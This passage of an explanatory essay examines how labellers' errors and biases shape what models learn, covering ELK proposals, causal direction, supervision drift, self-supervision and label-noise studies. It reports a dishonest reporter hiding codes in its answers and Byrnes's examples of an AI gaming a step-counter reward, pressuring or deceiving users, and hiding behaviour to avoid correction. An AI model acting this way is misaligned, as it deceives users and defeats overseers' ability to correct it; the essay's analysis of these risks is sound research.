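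Some of the counterexamples also work only in rather special circumstances. One family of proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some other task, because true answers should be the most useful. A dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by hiding a code in its answers. Developers can make such codes much harder to use by restricting answers to a few options and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals with such restrictions because the counterexamples to them needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

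ARC and Yudkowsky also disagree about which part of the problem is harder. Yudkowsky's argument concerns wrong labels, but ARC thinks there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate these, and regards the tie under correct labels as the more fundamental obstacle. For example, ARC suggests that developers count an answer as wrong only if a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that the translator isn't penalised for departing from people's arbitrary choices. A second AI could point out how a person might be mistaken, and the person could then leave doubtful cases unlabelled. If a reporter can learn to translate from only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. People can also recheck or discard the few examples that have an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns.

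In the stamp example, if the labeller had left the 50 stamped images unlabelled, both rules would fit all 950 remaining labels. The labels would no longer favour the wrong rule over the right one, and which rule the model learned would depend on the algorithm's inductive bias. The two views largely agree about what would remain to be solved at that point.

### Which comes first, the input or the label

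Where a label comes from can affect whether the relation between inputs and labels stays the same when conditions change, even when nobody is mistaken and no model is simulating anyone. Researchers write this relation as P(y | x), the probability of label *y* given input *x*.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues distinguish causal learning, where the input causes the label, from anticausal learning, where the label causes the input. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They assume that the process turning a cause into an effect is independent of how common each cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. If *x* causes *y*, that process is P(y | x), which should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes. If *y* causes *x*, the stable process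 is P(x | y), and P(y | x) changes with the frequency of each label.

The change can be large, as with a medical test that is positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't. At a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 patients have the disease, 450 ill people and 50 healthy people test positive, so a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. In a screening programme where 10% of 1,000 people have it, 90 ill people and 90 healthy people test positive, so the chance is only 50%. A model trained at the clinic to predict disease from the test result would still estimate 90% in the screening programme, even if every diagnosis in its training data was correct.

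This particular shift is easy to correct if someone knows how common the disease is in the new population, which determines the new probabilities P′(y):

P′(y | x) = P(x | y) P′(y) / Σ P(x | y) P′(y)

The sum in the denominator runs over the possible labels. The correction fails if the disease has begun to produce different symptoms. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a symptom is no longer a usable sign of a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces it, and that several shifts may happen at once in real systems.

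How a dataset is collected can reverse the causal direction of a task. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction between causal and anticausal learning to language data. When a person reads an article and writes a summary, the article causes the summary, so learning to summarise is causal. Guessing from a review whether the reviewer liked the product is anticausal, because the opinion came before the review. Question answering can be either. Annotators for the SQuAD dataset started from a text and wrote questions that it answers, so learning to predict the answers is anticausal. In Natural Questions, the answers came after real search queries, so learning to predict them is causal.

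Human labels therefore have an advantage when the mix of inputs changes. If an annotator works only from *x* and follows the same rule everywhere, a model of that rule should still apply. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the model may need adapting even then, because with limited data it may have fitted the rule well only for the inputs that were common in training.

But the labeller's rule, which stays the same, may not be the rule anyone wanted. Suppose the clinic's labels came from a technician who wrote "ill" next to every positive test without learning who was ill. The relation between test and label would be the same at the clinic and in the screening programme, and a model trained on the technician's labels would reproduce them perfectly in both places. But half the people it labelled ill in the screening programme would be healthy.

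Annotators also sometimes use information that isn't in *x*. The radiologist who wrote about the patient with lymphoma had the patient's history as well as the X-ray, but a model trained on the images doesn't have that history. If the patients at a hospital change, the relationship between an image and what a radiologist writes about it may change too. Jin and colleagues likewise treat independence as an approximation that fails, for instance, if a teacher adjusts a question to suit the student who will answer it.

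Much of the evidence for the theory tests a different prediction, that extra unlabelled inputs should help a model only when the task isn't causal. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) presents this alongside the prediction that P(y | x) should stay the same under a change of inputs only when the task is causal. Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction about unlabelled inputs by re-analysing other researchers' results on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets that they considered anticausal and usually made little difference on the nine they considered causal. Jin and colleagues later reviewed over 100 findings about unlabelled data and 30 about adapting models to new kinds of text, and found both sets consistent with the theory. The 30 findings about adaptation are more directly relevant to distribution shift, but comparisons across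 published studies can't isolate the effect of causal direction, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Supervision drift

The relation between inputs and labels can also change because the labelling process itself changes. If radiologists adopted a new report template that the labelling program misread, identical X-rays would start to receive different labels. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this supervision drift. They define it as a difference between two contexts, *c* and *c′*, in the relation between inputs and indirect labels:

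P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

They use the older term concept drift only for changes over time in the relation between inputs and a stable true answer. But the formula alone doesn't separate the two. The medical test also satisfies it, because a positive result means something different at the clinic than in the screening programme, even though nobody has changed how they diagnose the disease.

Their case study uses public data on CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that cuts chosen RNA molecules to reduce gene activity. The team inferred how well the cuts worked from changes in RNA levels, because the data don't record it directly. Researchers took measurements in two human cell lines, HEK293FT and K562, two days after switching the tool on, and in HEK293FT again after seven days. Each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts was one example, with its abundance and its rank within the sample as the input. The label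 was the Day 7 response in HEK293FT minus the Day 2 response. The team computed the labels once and used them in every test.

The table gives results for ridge regression, a standard linear method. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The rank correlation measures how well the model ranks the transcripts. The stricter labels come from a check in which the team built labels from one set of transcripts and tested the models on another.

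| Training data → test data | R², original labels | Rank correlation, original labels | R², stricter labels | Rank correlation, stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT Day 2 → HEK293FT Day 2 | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| K562 Day 2 → HEK293FT Day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 | −0.205 |
| HEK293FT Day 2 → HEK293FT Day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

With the original labels, the model transferred fairly well between cell lines and failed completely across time. Two more flexible methods, random forests and XGBoost, also failed across time. The correlation between a transcript's abundance and its label was −0.468 on Day 2 in HEK293FT and −0.001 on Day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the relation between inputs and labels had drifted, and recommend comparing such correlations across contexts before relying on a model.

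At least part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that the label is Day 7 minus Day 2 and so includes the Day 2 measurement. A transcript that happens to measure high on Day 2 will tend to have a lower label even if nothing biological has changed, and a model can learn this from Day 2 inputs. The same relation needn't hold when Day 7 measurements replace those inputs. Shoeibi and colleagues argue that leaked information would have raised the scores across time, but a model that had learned this relation would probably fail on Day 7 inputs.

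The stricter labels weaken the main finding further. Transfer between cell lines now fails too, with a lower R² than transfer across time, and the models predict little even within a single context. Shoeibi and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall pattern as unchanged. They also gave the models an indicator of the context, which predictably made no difference, because each model trained in only one context and the indicator never varied.

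Shoeibi and colleagues present the work as a single case study and acknowledge that it covers few contexts and gives no estimates of uncertainty. They also say that the Day 7 minus Day 2 response may not be a valid measure of the tool's effect at both times. The experiment changed the inputs but used the same labels in every test. To show that a change in the labeller causes such failures, an experiment would need to keep the inputs the same and change the labelling process.

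## The view that most learning should not rest on human labels

If models tend to learn the habits of whoever labelled their data, one response is to rely less on human labels. Researchers who favour this disagree about what should replace them. Some would have models learn about the world through self-supervision and use a few labels only to select which part of that knowledge to apply. Others would take labels from outcomes, such as whether a proof passes a checker or a patient recovers, so that a model can improve beyond what human judges would recognise as good.

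### Making labels from data

In next-word prediction, a program cuts a text after each word and uses the following word as the label. "The cat sat on the mat" yields five examples: the input "The" has the label "cat", the input "The cat" has the label "sat", and so on. For each input, the model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If the words of the text are w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

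L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every word after the first. With natural logarithms, a word that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word that it gave 1% adds 4.61. As with log loss in classification, the best possible prediction gives each word a probability equal to how often writers use it in that context.

Masked prediction hides or replaces some words in a passage and keeps the originals as labels. The model predicts them and can use the text on both sides of each gap. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an introduction by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, gives the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". A lion or cheetah could fill the first gap, and an antelope or wildebeest the second. If the sentence were set in a kitchen, a cat and a mouse would be better guesses. A model that fills such gaps well has learned something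 about animals, although nobody labelled any text for that purpose.

Images are harder to predict than words, because a model can score every word in a vocabulary but not every possible picture. LeCun (2019) points out in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* that a model trained to output one future frame of a video produces a blur, the average of all the possible futures. Squared loss rewards this averaging.

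Contrastive learning trains a network to compare images instead of predicting their pixels. A program takes a photograph of a car and makes two altered copies, perhaps shifting one and changing the colours of the other. A network converts each copy into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves the two embeddings closer together. The network could do this by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. To prevent it, the program also pairs copies of different photographs, and training pushes their embeddings apart. The program labels each pair "same photograph" or "different photograph" based on which photographs it copied.

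People still influence these labels by choosing the alterations. If the program changes colours, the network learns to ignore colour. This helps it recognise cars but would make it worse at sorting ripe fruit from unripe.

Even when pretraining uses no human labels, fine-tuning usually does. Meta AI pretrained an image model called SEER on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, where human labels still determined which answers counted as correct. SEER reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

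### LeCun's cake

LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, summed up the case for self-supervision by comparing intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake, he said, is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning, and the cherry is reinforcement learning. The technology news site Synced (2019) traces the comparison to a 2016 conference. In 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", because the labels come from the data.

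In his 2019 slides, LeCun estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some samples, supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and self-supervised learning millions of bits per sample. A label that picks one of 1,000 equally likely categories provides about 10 bits, which matches the bottom of his range for supervised learning, and a frame of video contains far more.

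LeCun also objected that reinforcement learning needs too many attempts. One program needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level at Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes, and a StarCraft program needed the equivalent of 200 years. Developers can run a game faster than real time, but they can't speed up the physical world, where mistakes may also be fatal.

Counting bits doesn't show how useful they are. Much of the information in a video frame describes details such as the texture of leaves, which may be irrelevant to the task. A few bits can matter a great deal if they determine which of two rules a model applies.

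### Using a few labels to select a rule

*Just Ask for Generalization* proposes training a model to imitate both good and bad behaviour, giving it a description of each, and then asking it for good behaviour. It cites AlphaStar, the StarCraft program in LeCun's example. AlphaStar's developers found that imitating all human players, with each player's skill level as an extra input, worked better than imitating only the experts.

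*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to chat assistants. To predict text well, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training on an input *x* and an answer *y* favours the characters who would answer *x* with *y*. This could explain an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training labels did not mention states, but a writer who uses those bird names probably lived when there were 38.

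The selection claim can be written using Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let *I* be the intended rule and *H* the labeller's rule:

odds of I over H after training = prior odds × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, I) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, H)

The product runs over the labelled examples. On this account, pretraining sets the prior odds, which could favour the intended rule if that rule is simpler or more common in the pretraining data.

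Suppose the prior odds favour the intended rule over the labeller's rule by 1,000 to 1. The labels are "yes" or "no", and to allow for slips, each rule assigns a 90% probability to its own answer and 10% to the other. When the labeller makes a systematic error, the recorded label has a probability of 0.1 under the intended rule and 0.9 under the labeller's rule, so it favours the labeller's rule by 9 to 1. One such label reduces the odds to about 111 to 1, a second to about 12 to 1, and a third to about 1.4 to 1. After a fourth, the odds favour the labeller's rule by about 6.6 to 1.

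Labels on which the two rules agree don't favour either one, because both rules give them the same probability. Collecting more labels with the same share of systematic errors therefore favours the labeller's rule, as it did with the stamped images. This is an argument for fine-tuning on a few carefully checked labels instead of many made carelessly.

The figure of 1,000 to 1 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure such odds for a real pair of rules in a large model. The calculation also assumes that training gives each label its full weight as evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula by showing language models up to 128 examples of a character's answers in a prompt. For one Llama model, the formula's predictions on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98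 with the model's behaviour. But the formula needed an adjustment because each further example added less evidence than the one before.

*Belief or Circuitry* (2026) uses an adjusted formula of this kind to calculate how many examples it takes to overturn the prior:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds for the hypothesis that the examples support, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* sets how quickly further examples lose their effect. With the odds above and *α* = 0, *N\** is about 3.1, so the fourth wrong label makes that hypothesis more likely than not. With *α* = 0.5, *N\** is about 9.9, so it would take ten wrong labels.

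Those experiments changed only the prompt, not the model's weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that similar reasoning predicts what happens during training. They trained small models on sets of related tasks, which a model could either memorise or solve by a general method. Which strategy it used depended on how well each one fitted the data and how complex it was. For some sets of tasks, the model first learned the general method and later switched to memorising. This supports the idea that a model can learn a simple rule first and later replace it with one that fits the data better, though neither strategy here reproduced a labeller's mistakes.

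Anthropic summarises the persona work in *Persona selection model*. It is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure whether later training also gives them goals of their own, or whether the account will still fit future assistants.

### Text is written by people

One objection is that the text used for self-supervision contains people's mistakes. A next-word label is always accurate about which word came next, even when the writer was wrong. If 70% of the web pages that answer a medical question repeat a myth, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 70%, and training on more pages with the same mix of answers only makes that estimate more precise.

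In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), a post generally optimistic about self-supervised learning, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it is hard to train a system to answer questions by rewarding good answers. People most want answers to questions they can't answer themselves, and the training set may contain mistakes. Self-supervised learning doesn't need such answers because it only aims to build a model of the world. Developers would still have to find a way to get useful answers out of that model, which Byrnes thought would be difficult but probably easier than training a system by rewarding good answers.

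A commenter replied that a language model trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would only repeat what people have said about curing it. Byrnes disagreed, giving the example of a model that has to predict the missing words in a journal article's description of how a treated cell looked under a microscope. Understanding biology better improves the prediction, even after the model understands it better than any person does. Developers could then ask the model about an experiment that nobody has run.

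The commenter accepted that training might push a model beyond human knowledge, but doubted that its output would reflect what it had learned. The commenter argued that the model would still produce the most likely continuation of the prompt, which would be unreliable on topics where human writing is unreliable.

Byrnes's answer relies on selecting which kind of writing the model imitates. A language model can imitate both school essays and fan fiction, so it must distinguish the contexts in which people write differently. In the medical example, suppose that pages citing journal articles are right 95% of the time. A model that has learned this will give the correct answer a 95% probability when the prompt resembles such a page. Byrnes suggested adding a special marker to the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, then including that marker in questions to the model.

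The 50 markers are labels that someone has to assign. They could mean "this is true" or "this impresses the person who chose the articles", and if that person chose well, both rules fit all 50 articles equally well. The model's choice between them on a new question would depend on its prior. Byrnes also recognised that no existing article contains truths beyond human knowledge, so the model would have to extend the marker's meaning to a kind of text it had never seen. He called extracting such information a hard, open problem, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction. Researchers have since tried to elicit a model's knowledge without any outside labels.

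### Learning from outcomes

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want to reduce the role of human data much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. If the expert underrates an unusual but excellent plan, training discourages the system from proposing it. They think relying on such judgements usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

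Proponents of this view would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what an action does. An expert who reads a cake recipe and guesses how good it is gives a prejudgement, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward. Human opinions can therefore still be used if they concern the result. Other grounded signals include exam marks, resting heart rate and the measured strength of a new material.

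Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would have thought of.

Silver and Sutton also argue from the history of science. A system trained only on human answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms. People moved beyond such explanations by running experiments and changing their minds, which a system with no access to the world could not do.

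The claim about a ceiling is probably too strong. If Byrnes is right about the microscope example, predicting human-written reports of experiments could teach a model things the writers didn't know. In weak-to-strong experiments, student models sometimes outperform the weaker models that labelled their data. But a system that can test its answers has a much more direct way to discover that a labeller was wrong.

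### The check is also a labeller

Labels based on outcomes still depend on how those outcomes are measured. For example, a developer could replace chest X-ray labels that a program extracted from reports with the results of later laboratory tests for infection. This would remove the program's errors, but doctors choose which patients to test, and the tests can also be wrong.

The gap matters more when the system can influence the measurement. Silver and Sutton suggest that an assistant helping someone get fit could earn a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), points out that a wearable tracker would probably count the steps, so an AI could increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The intended rule is "reward walking", and the labeller's rule is "reward movements that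 the tracker registers". The two rules agree while the user wears the tracker and walks normally, but a search for more reward leads to the cases where they differ, as in Yudkowsky's argument about human raters.

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this objection. They propose a reward function that is a neural network, combining different signals according to the user's goal. The user would say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the combination, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning from outcomes. If an AI pursued a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, signs of human concern would lead to a correction before the AI did too much damage. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

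Byrnes replied that the user's satisfaction is another measurement, which an AI could raise by pressuring or deceiving the user. He also argued that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous when an AI pursues it hard enough. Developers can currently fix a bad reward by watching what the system does, changing the reward and retraining. Byrnes expects this to work for some time but to fail once a system can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour.

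His most alarming conclusions depend on systems with that ability, but the basic problem doesn't. The problem is less serious the more closely the check matches what people want. A proof checker comes very close, if someone has stated the theorem correctly. Unit tests are less reliable, because a program can pass them without doing its job, and a step counter is an even weaker measure of fitness. The strongest results for verifiable rewards are therefore in areas where the problem is smallest. For goals that are harder to check, Silver and Sutton's proposal brings back human judgement, though people would judge consequences instead of plans.

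Silver is now trying to take the approach further at Ineffable Intelligence, which he left Google DeepMind to found (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The new laboratory had seven cofounders, including Silver, by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

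A system without pretraining would not inherit mistakes from human text, but it would also lack the prior that the selection claim relies on. Training on what people write about fitness gives a model some basis for interpreting "improve my fitness" as they would, but training only on step-counter readings does not. Byrnes similarly thinks that today's language models are mostly kind because they learned from human writing, and that an agent trained mainly on outcomes would not tend to be kind unless its reward function somehow produced that tendency.

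## Do labellers' errors cancel out or get learned?

The example of the stamped images showed that the error rate alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns. A model can learn the right rule from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the correct label is the most common one for every kind of input. Where a wrong label is more common than the correct one, a model that fits the labels well will learn the error.

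### How many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and *p(x)* is the probability that input *x* truly belongs to class 1. The labeller gives the wrong label with probability *r(x)*, which can differ between inputs but does not depend on the true class. An input can get the label 1 because it belongs to class 1 and the labeller is right, or because it belongs to class 0 and the labeller is wrong. The probability of the label 1 is therefore

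(1 − r(x)) p(x) + r(x) (1 − p(x)) = (1 − 2r(x)) p(x) + r(x)

The best classifier chooses whichever class is more likely, so it only matters whether this probability is above or below one half. Subtracting one half from it gives

(1 − 2r(x)) (p(x) − ½)

Wherever *r(x)* is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the more likely label is also the more likely class and the best classifier is the same as with perfect labels. If *r(x)* is above one half, the factor is negative, and the classifier that fits the labels best gives the wrong answer. On the stamped images, *r(x)* was 1. But a labeller who is wrong 45% of the time on every input leaves the best classifier unchanged.

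Even when errors cancel out, they increase the number of labels needed. With an error rate of 45%, an input that certainly belongs to class 1 gets the label 1 only 55% of the time, and it takes many labels to detect such a small majority. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model of random flips in 1988, and the number of examples in their guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the error rate. At an error rate of 45%, that is 100 times as many examples as with perfect labels.

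Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues studied a harder case in 2013, in which the labeller makes more mistakes on one class than on the other. Let *a* be the probability of mislabelling an input from class 1, and *b* the probability of mislabelling one from class 0. If *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the label 1 is the more likely one only when

p(x) > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a program that labels X-rays misses 40% of pneumonia cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other images as positive. A model trained to predict the more likely label will then answer "positive" only when the chance of pneumonia is above 80%, instead of 50%. For example, if an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, only 45% of X-rays like it get a positive label, so the model will answer "negative". Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct this by having the model answer "positive" whenever it predicts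 at least a 35% chance of a positive label, which corresponds to a 50% chance of pneumonia. Finding those rates usually requires checking a sample of labels against a better source.

With more than two classes, the correct label only has to be more common than each of the others, so it doesn't need a majority.

### Majority votes

Asking several people is the usual remedy for mistakes, and it works or fails for the same reason. Suppose five annotators independently sort images into two classes, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

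10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Suppose some images are misleading, and each annotator labels those correctly only 40% of the time. The same sum with 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.32, so the majority is right less often than a single annotator. With 101 annotators, the majority would label almost every ordinary image correctly but only about 2% of the misleading ones.

If one image in ten is misleading, a vote of five raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%, even though it makes the labels for the misleading images worse. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would miss this. Collecting one label per image doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that treats similar images alike in effect pools their labels. With enough data, it behaves like a vote of very many annotators.

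Voting also helps less if the annotators share their mistakes or if one of them is badly biased. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge whether passages from company accounts complied with particular paragraphs of the International Financial Reporting Standards, answering "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". Financial analysts then labelled the 8,837 pairs of passage and paragraph on which the models disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the analysts on 73.7% of these, Claude Sonnet 4 on 67.2% and GPT-4.1 on 18.3%. The majority vote matched them on 64.1%, which is worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

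GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these pairs, while the analysts did so on 15.8%. Its vote was almost fixed, so the majority was wrong whenever either of the other two models also wrongly answered "not complied". The comparison covers only pairs on which the models disagreed, so it doesn't show how well voting works on the whole dataset.

### Random errors and human errors

Early experiments on neural networks mostly used random errors, with encouraging results. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks still recognised more than 90% of new digits. With ten digits to choose from, about ten of the 100 random labels will be correct by chance, so each image has about 11 correct labels and ten for each wrong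 digit, which was enough of a lead for the networks to learn the correct one.

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as trucks and deer. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel its 50,000 training images, whose correct labels were already known. Three workers labelled each image, and the resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N.

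For comparison, Wei and colleagues created artificial labels that confused categories at the same rates as the workers had. If the workers had called 10% of the trucks cars, the artificial labels would call a random 10% of the trucks cars. The team then trained the same kind of network on each set of labels. The network trained on the original labels classified 92.9% of the test images correctly.

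| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human errors did more damage than artificial ones at every level. A network trained on labels with 17% artificial errors beat one trained on labels with 9% human errors. Voting roughly halved the number of errors, but the remaining ones still didn't behave like random errors. The last row exaggerates what happens in practice, since no worker was wrong 40% of the time and the team deliberately chose a wrong label whenever a worker had given one.

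People's labelling mistakes are concentrated on particular images. Wei and colleagues divided the images in each category into five groups of similar appearance, and found that the workers' error rates differed between groups far more than chance would explain. The networks also became confident about wrong human labels more readily than about wrong artificial ones. The workers' mistakes overlapped too. If they had been independent, at least one of the three workers would have been wrong on about 44% of the images, but this happened on only 40%. On about 240 images, all three gave the same wrong label.

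The difference nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, where human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones did. About 40% of the workers' labels there differed from the official ones, but not all of those were mistakes. For instance, some photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to choose "man".

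### Annotators who write the inputs

The CIFAR-10N workers labelled existing images. For many language datasets, paid workers instead write the inputs, and a model can then learn the writers' habits even if every label is correct.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets containing text written by annotators. In MNLI, an annotator receives a sentence and writes a second sentence that the first implies, contradicts or leaves open. The label is therefore set beforehand and influences what the annotator writes. The other two datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. A few annotators wrote most of the questions in both, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

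Geva and colleagues first gave BERT, a language model, an extra input identifying who wrote each example. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. BERT could also often recognise CommonsenseQA's most productive writers from their questions alone, but it struggled to do so on MNLI.

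The more important test used questions from people who had written none of BERT's training data. On OpenBookQA, BERT scored between 12 and 23 points lower on questions from each of five groups of unseen authors than on randomly chosen questions. The size of the largest drop is uncertain because that group wrote fewer than 50 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

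Some authors might write harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific author's questions into the training data. BERT's accuracy on that author's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both multiple-choice datasets. If the questions had only been harder, a few more examples should not have helped so much. On MNLI, the same change made little difference, perhaps because the dataset is much larger and less dominated by a few people.

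In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 people to write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded how long each question took and what the writers typed. They looked for signs of mental shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage, taking the answer from its first or last sentence, or always listing the correct answer first. Writers who took these shortcuts tended to score lower on a psychological test of whether people stop to question their first answer. Their questions were easier for models that could see only part of the material, such as the answer options without the passage.

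Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions from the third of question writers who relied most on a given shortcut, and compared them with models trained on questions from random writers. The models trained on the shortcut-takers' questions were about three points less accurate for five of the seven measures of shortcut use, and about equally accurate for the other two. This probably overstates the harm, because each model was tested on the questions left out of its training set, and using the shortcut-takers' questions for training left fewer easy ones for the test.

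Neither study measures the effect of labelling errors. A new author brings new kinds of questions as well as new habits in choosing answers, so part of the drop is an ordinary shift in the inputs. CIFAR-10N isolates labelling better, because the images stayed the same while the labels changed. The language results still matter to people building a dataset, and Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on questions from authors who wrote none of its training data.

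### When a model does the labelling

Models that label data also have blind spots, and can repeat the same errors across hundreds of thousands of examples. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen3.5, to label more than 300,000 photographs of retired data-centre hardware. The model had to choose among 24 types of part, such as hard drives and network cards, or use a separate "none" class for images that showed none of them.

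Human annotators marked 2,061 of the 9,761 test images "none". The model had labelled about four in five of these as a type of part. Five classifiers trained on the model's labels marked only 33% to 37% of the "none" images correctly, while one human annotator marked "none" on 62% of the images that another had.

The evidence is mixed on whether the classifiers inherited this weakness from Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 recognised only 22% of the "none" images when tested directly, so the classifiers did better than their labeller, as student models sometimes do. Their training data also included about 370,000 photographs of things like furniture and vehicles, which an earlier sorting step had put under "none". The hardest test images showed hardware that didn't belong to any of the 24 types. Gemma 3, which had labelled none of the data, recognised only 19%. The weakness may therefore be common among models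 of this kind, which would make it difficult to detect by comparing one model's labels with another's.

Two other results show more directly that the classifiers were learning the labeller's errors. As Lobandi and colleagues added training data, accuracy against human labels stopped improving after about a quarter of the data, but accuracy against model-made labels kept rising, as one would expect if the extra labels mainly taught the classifiers more about how Qwen3.5 labels images. The team had also kept near-copies of the test images out of the training data. Putting them back raised the score against model-made labels by 3.0 points and the score against human labels by less than 0.1, because the classifiers had memorised the labels on the copies, including the wrong ones.

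Annotators saw three suggested classes for each image, based on the models' labels, so the human labels weren't fully independent. The suggestions would tend to bring the human labels closer to the models', so the true gap could be larger.

#### Comparisons of human and model labels

Akasukpe and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same system on human labels and on model labels. The system searches company accounts for passages relevant to a given regulation. They trained two versions of it, each once on 1,616 pairs of regulation and passage that analysts had labelled as relevant, and once on 4,930 pairs that all three language models had labelled as relevant. The table shows how often each version found a relevant passage in its first 5 or 15 results.

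| Program | Training labels | Regulations seen in training, first 5 results | Unseen regulations, first 15 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Human | 6.2% | 36.0% |
| Version A | Model | 4.7% | 40.0% |
| Version B | Human | 7.8% | 32.0% |
| Version B | Model | 5.7% | 48.0% |

Training on human labels gave better results on familiar regulations, and training on model labels gave better results on new ones, but these differences are weak evidence. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, and there were only 25 unseen regulations, so each one counts for four percentage points. There were also three times as many model labels, which Akasukpe and colleagues think explains the advantage of model labels on new regulations. The analysts labelled pairs on which the models had disagreed, while the model labels came from pairs on which they all agreed. The experiment suggests that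 free model labels can be a reasonable substitute for a smaller number of expensive human ones, but it can't show whether a human label is more useful than a model label for the same pair.

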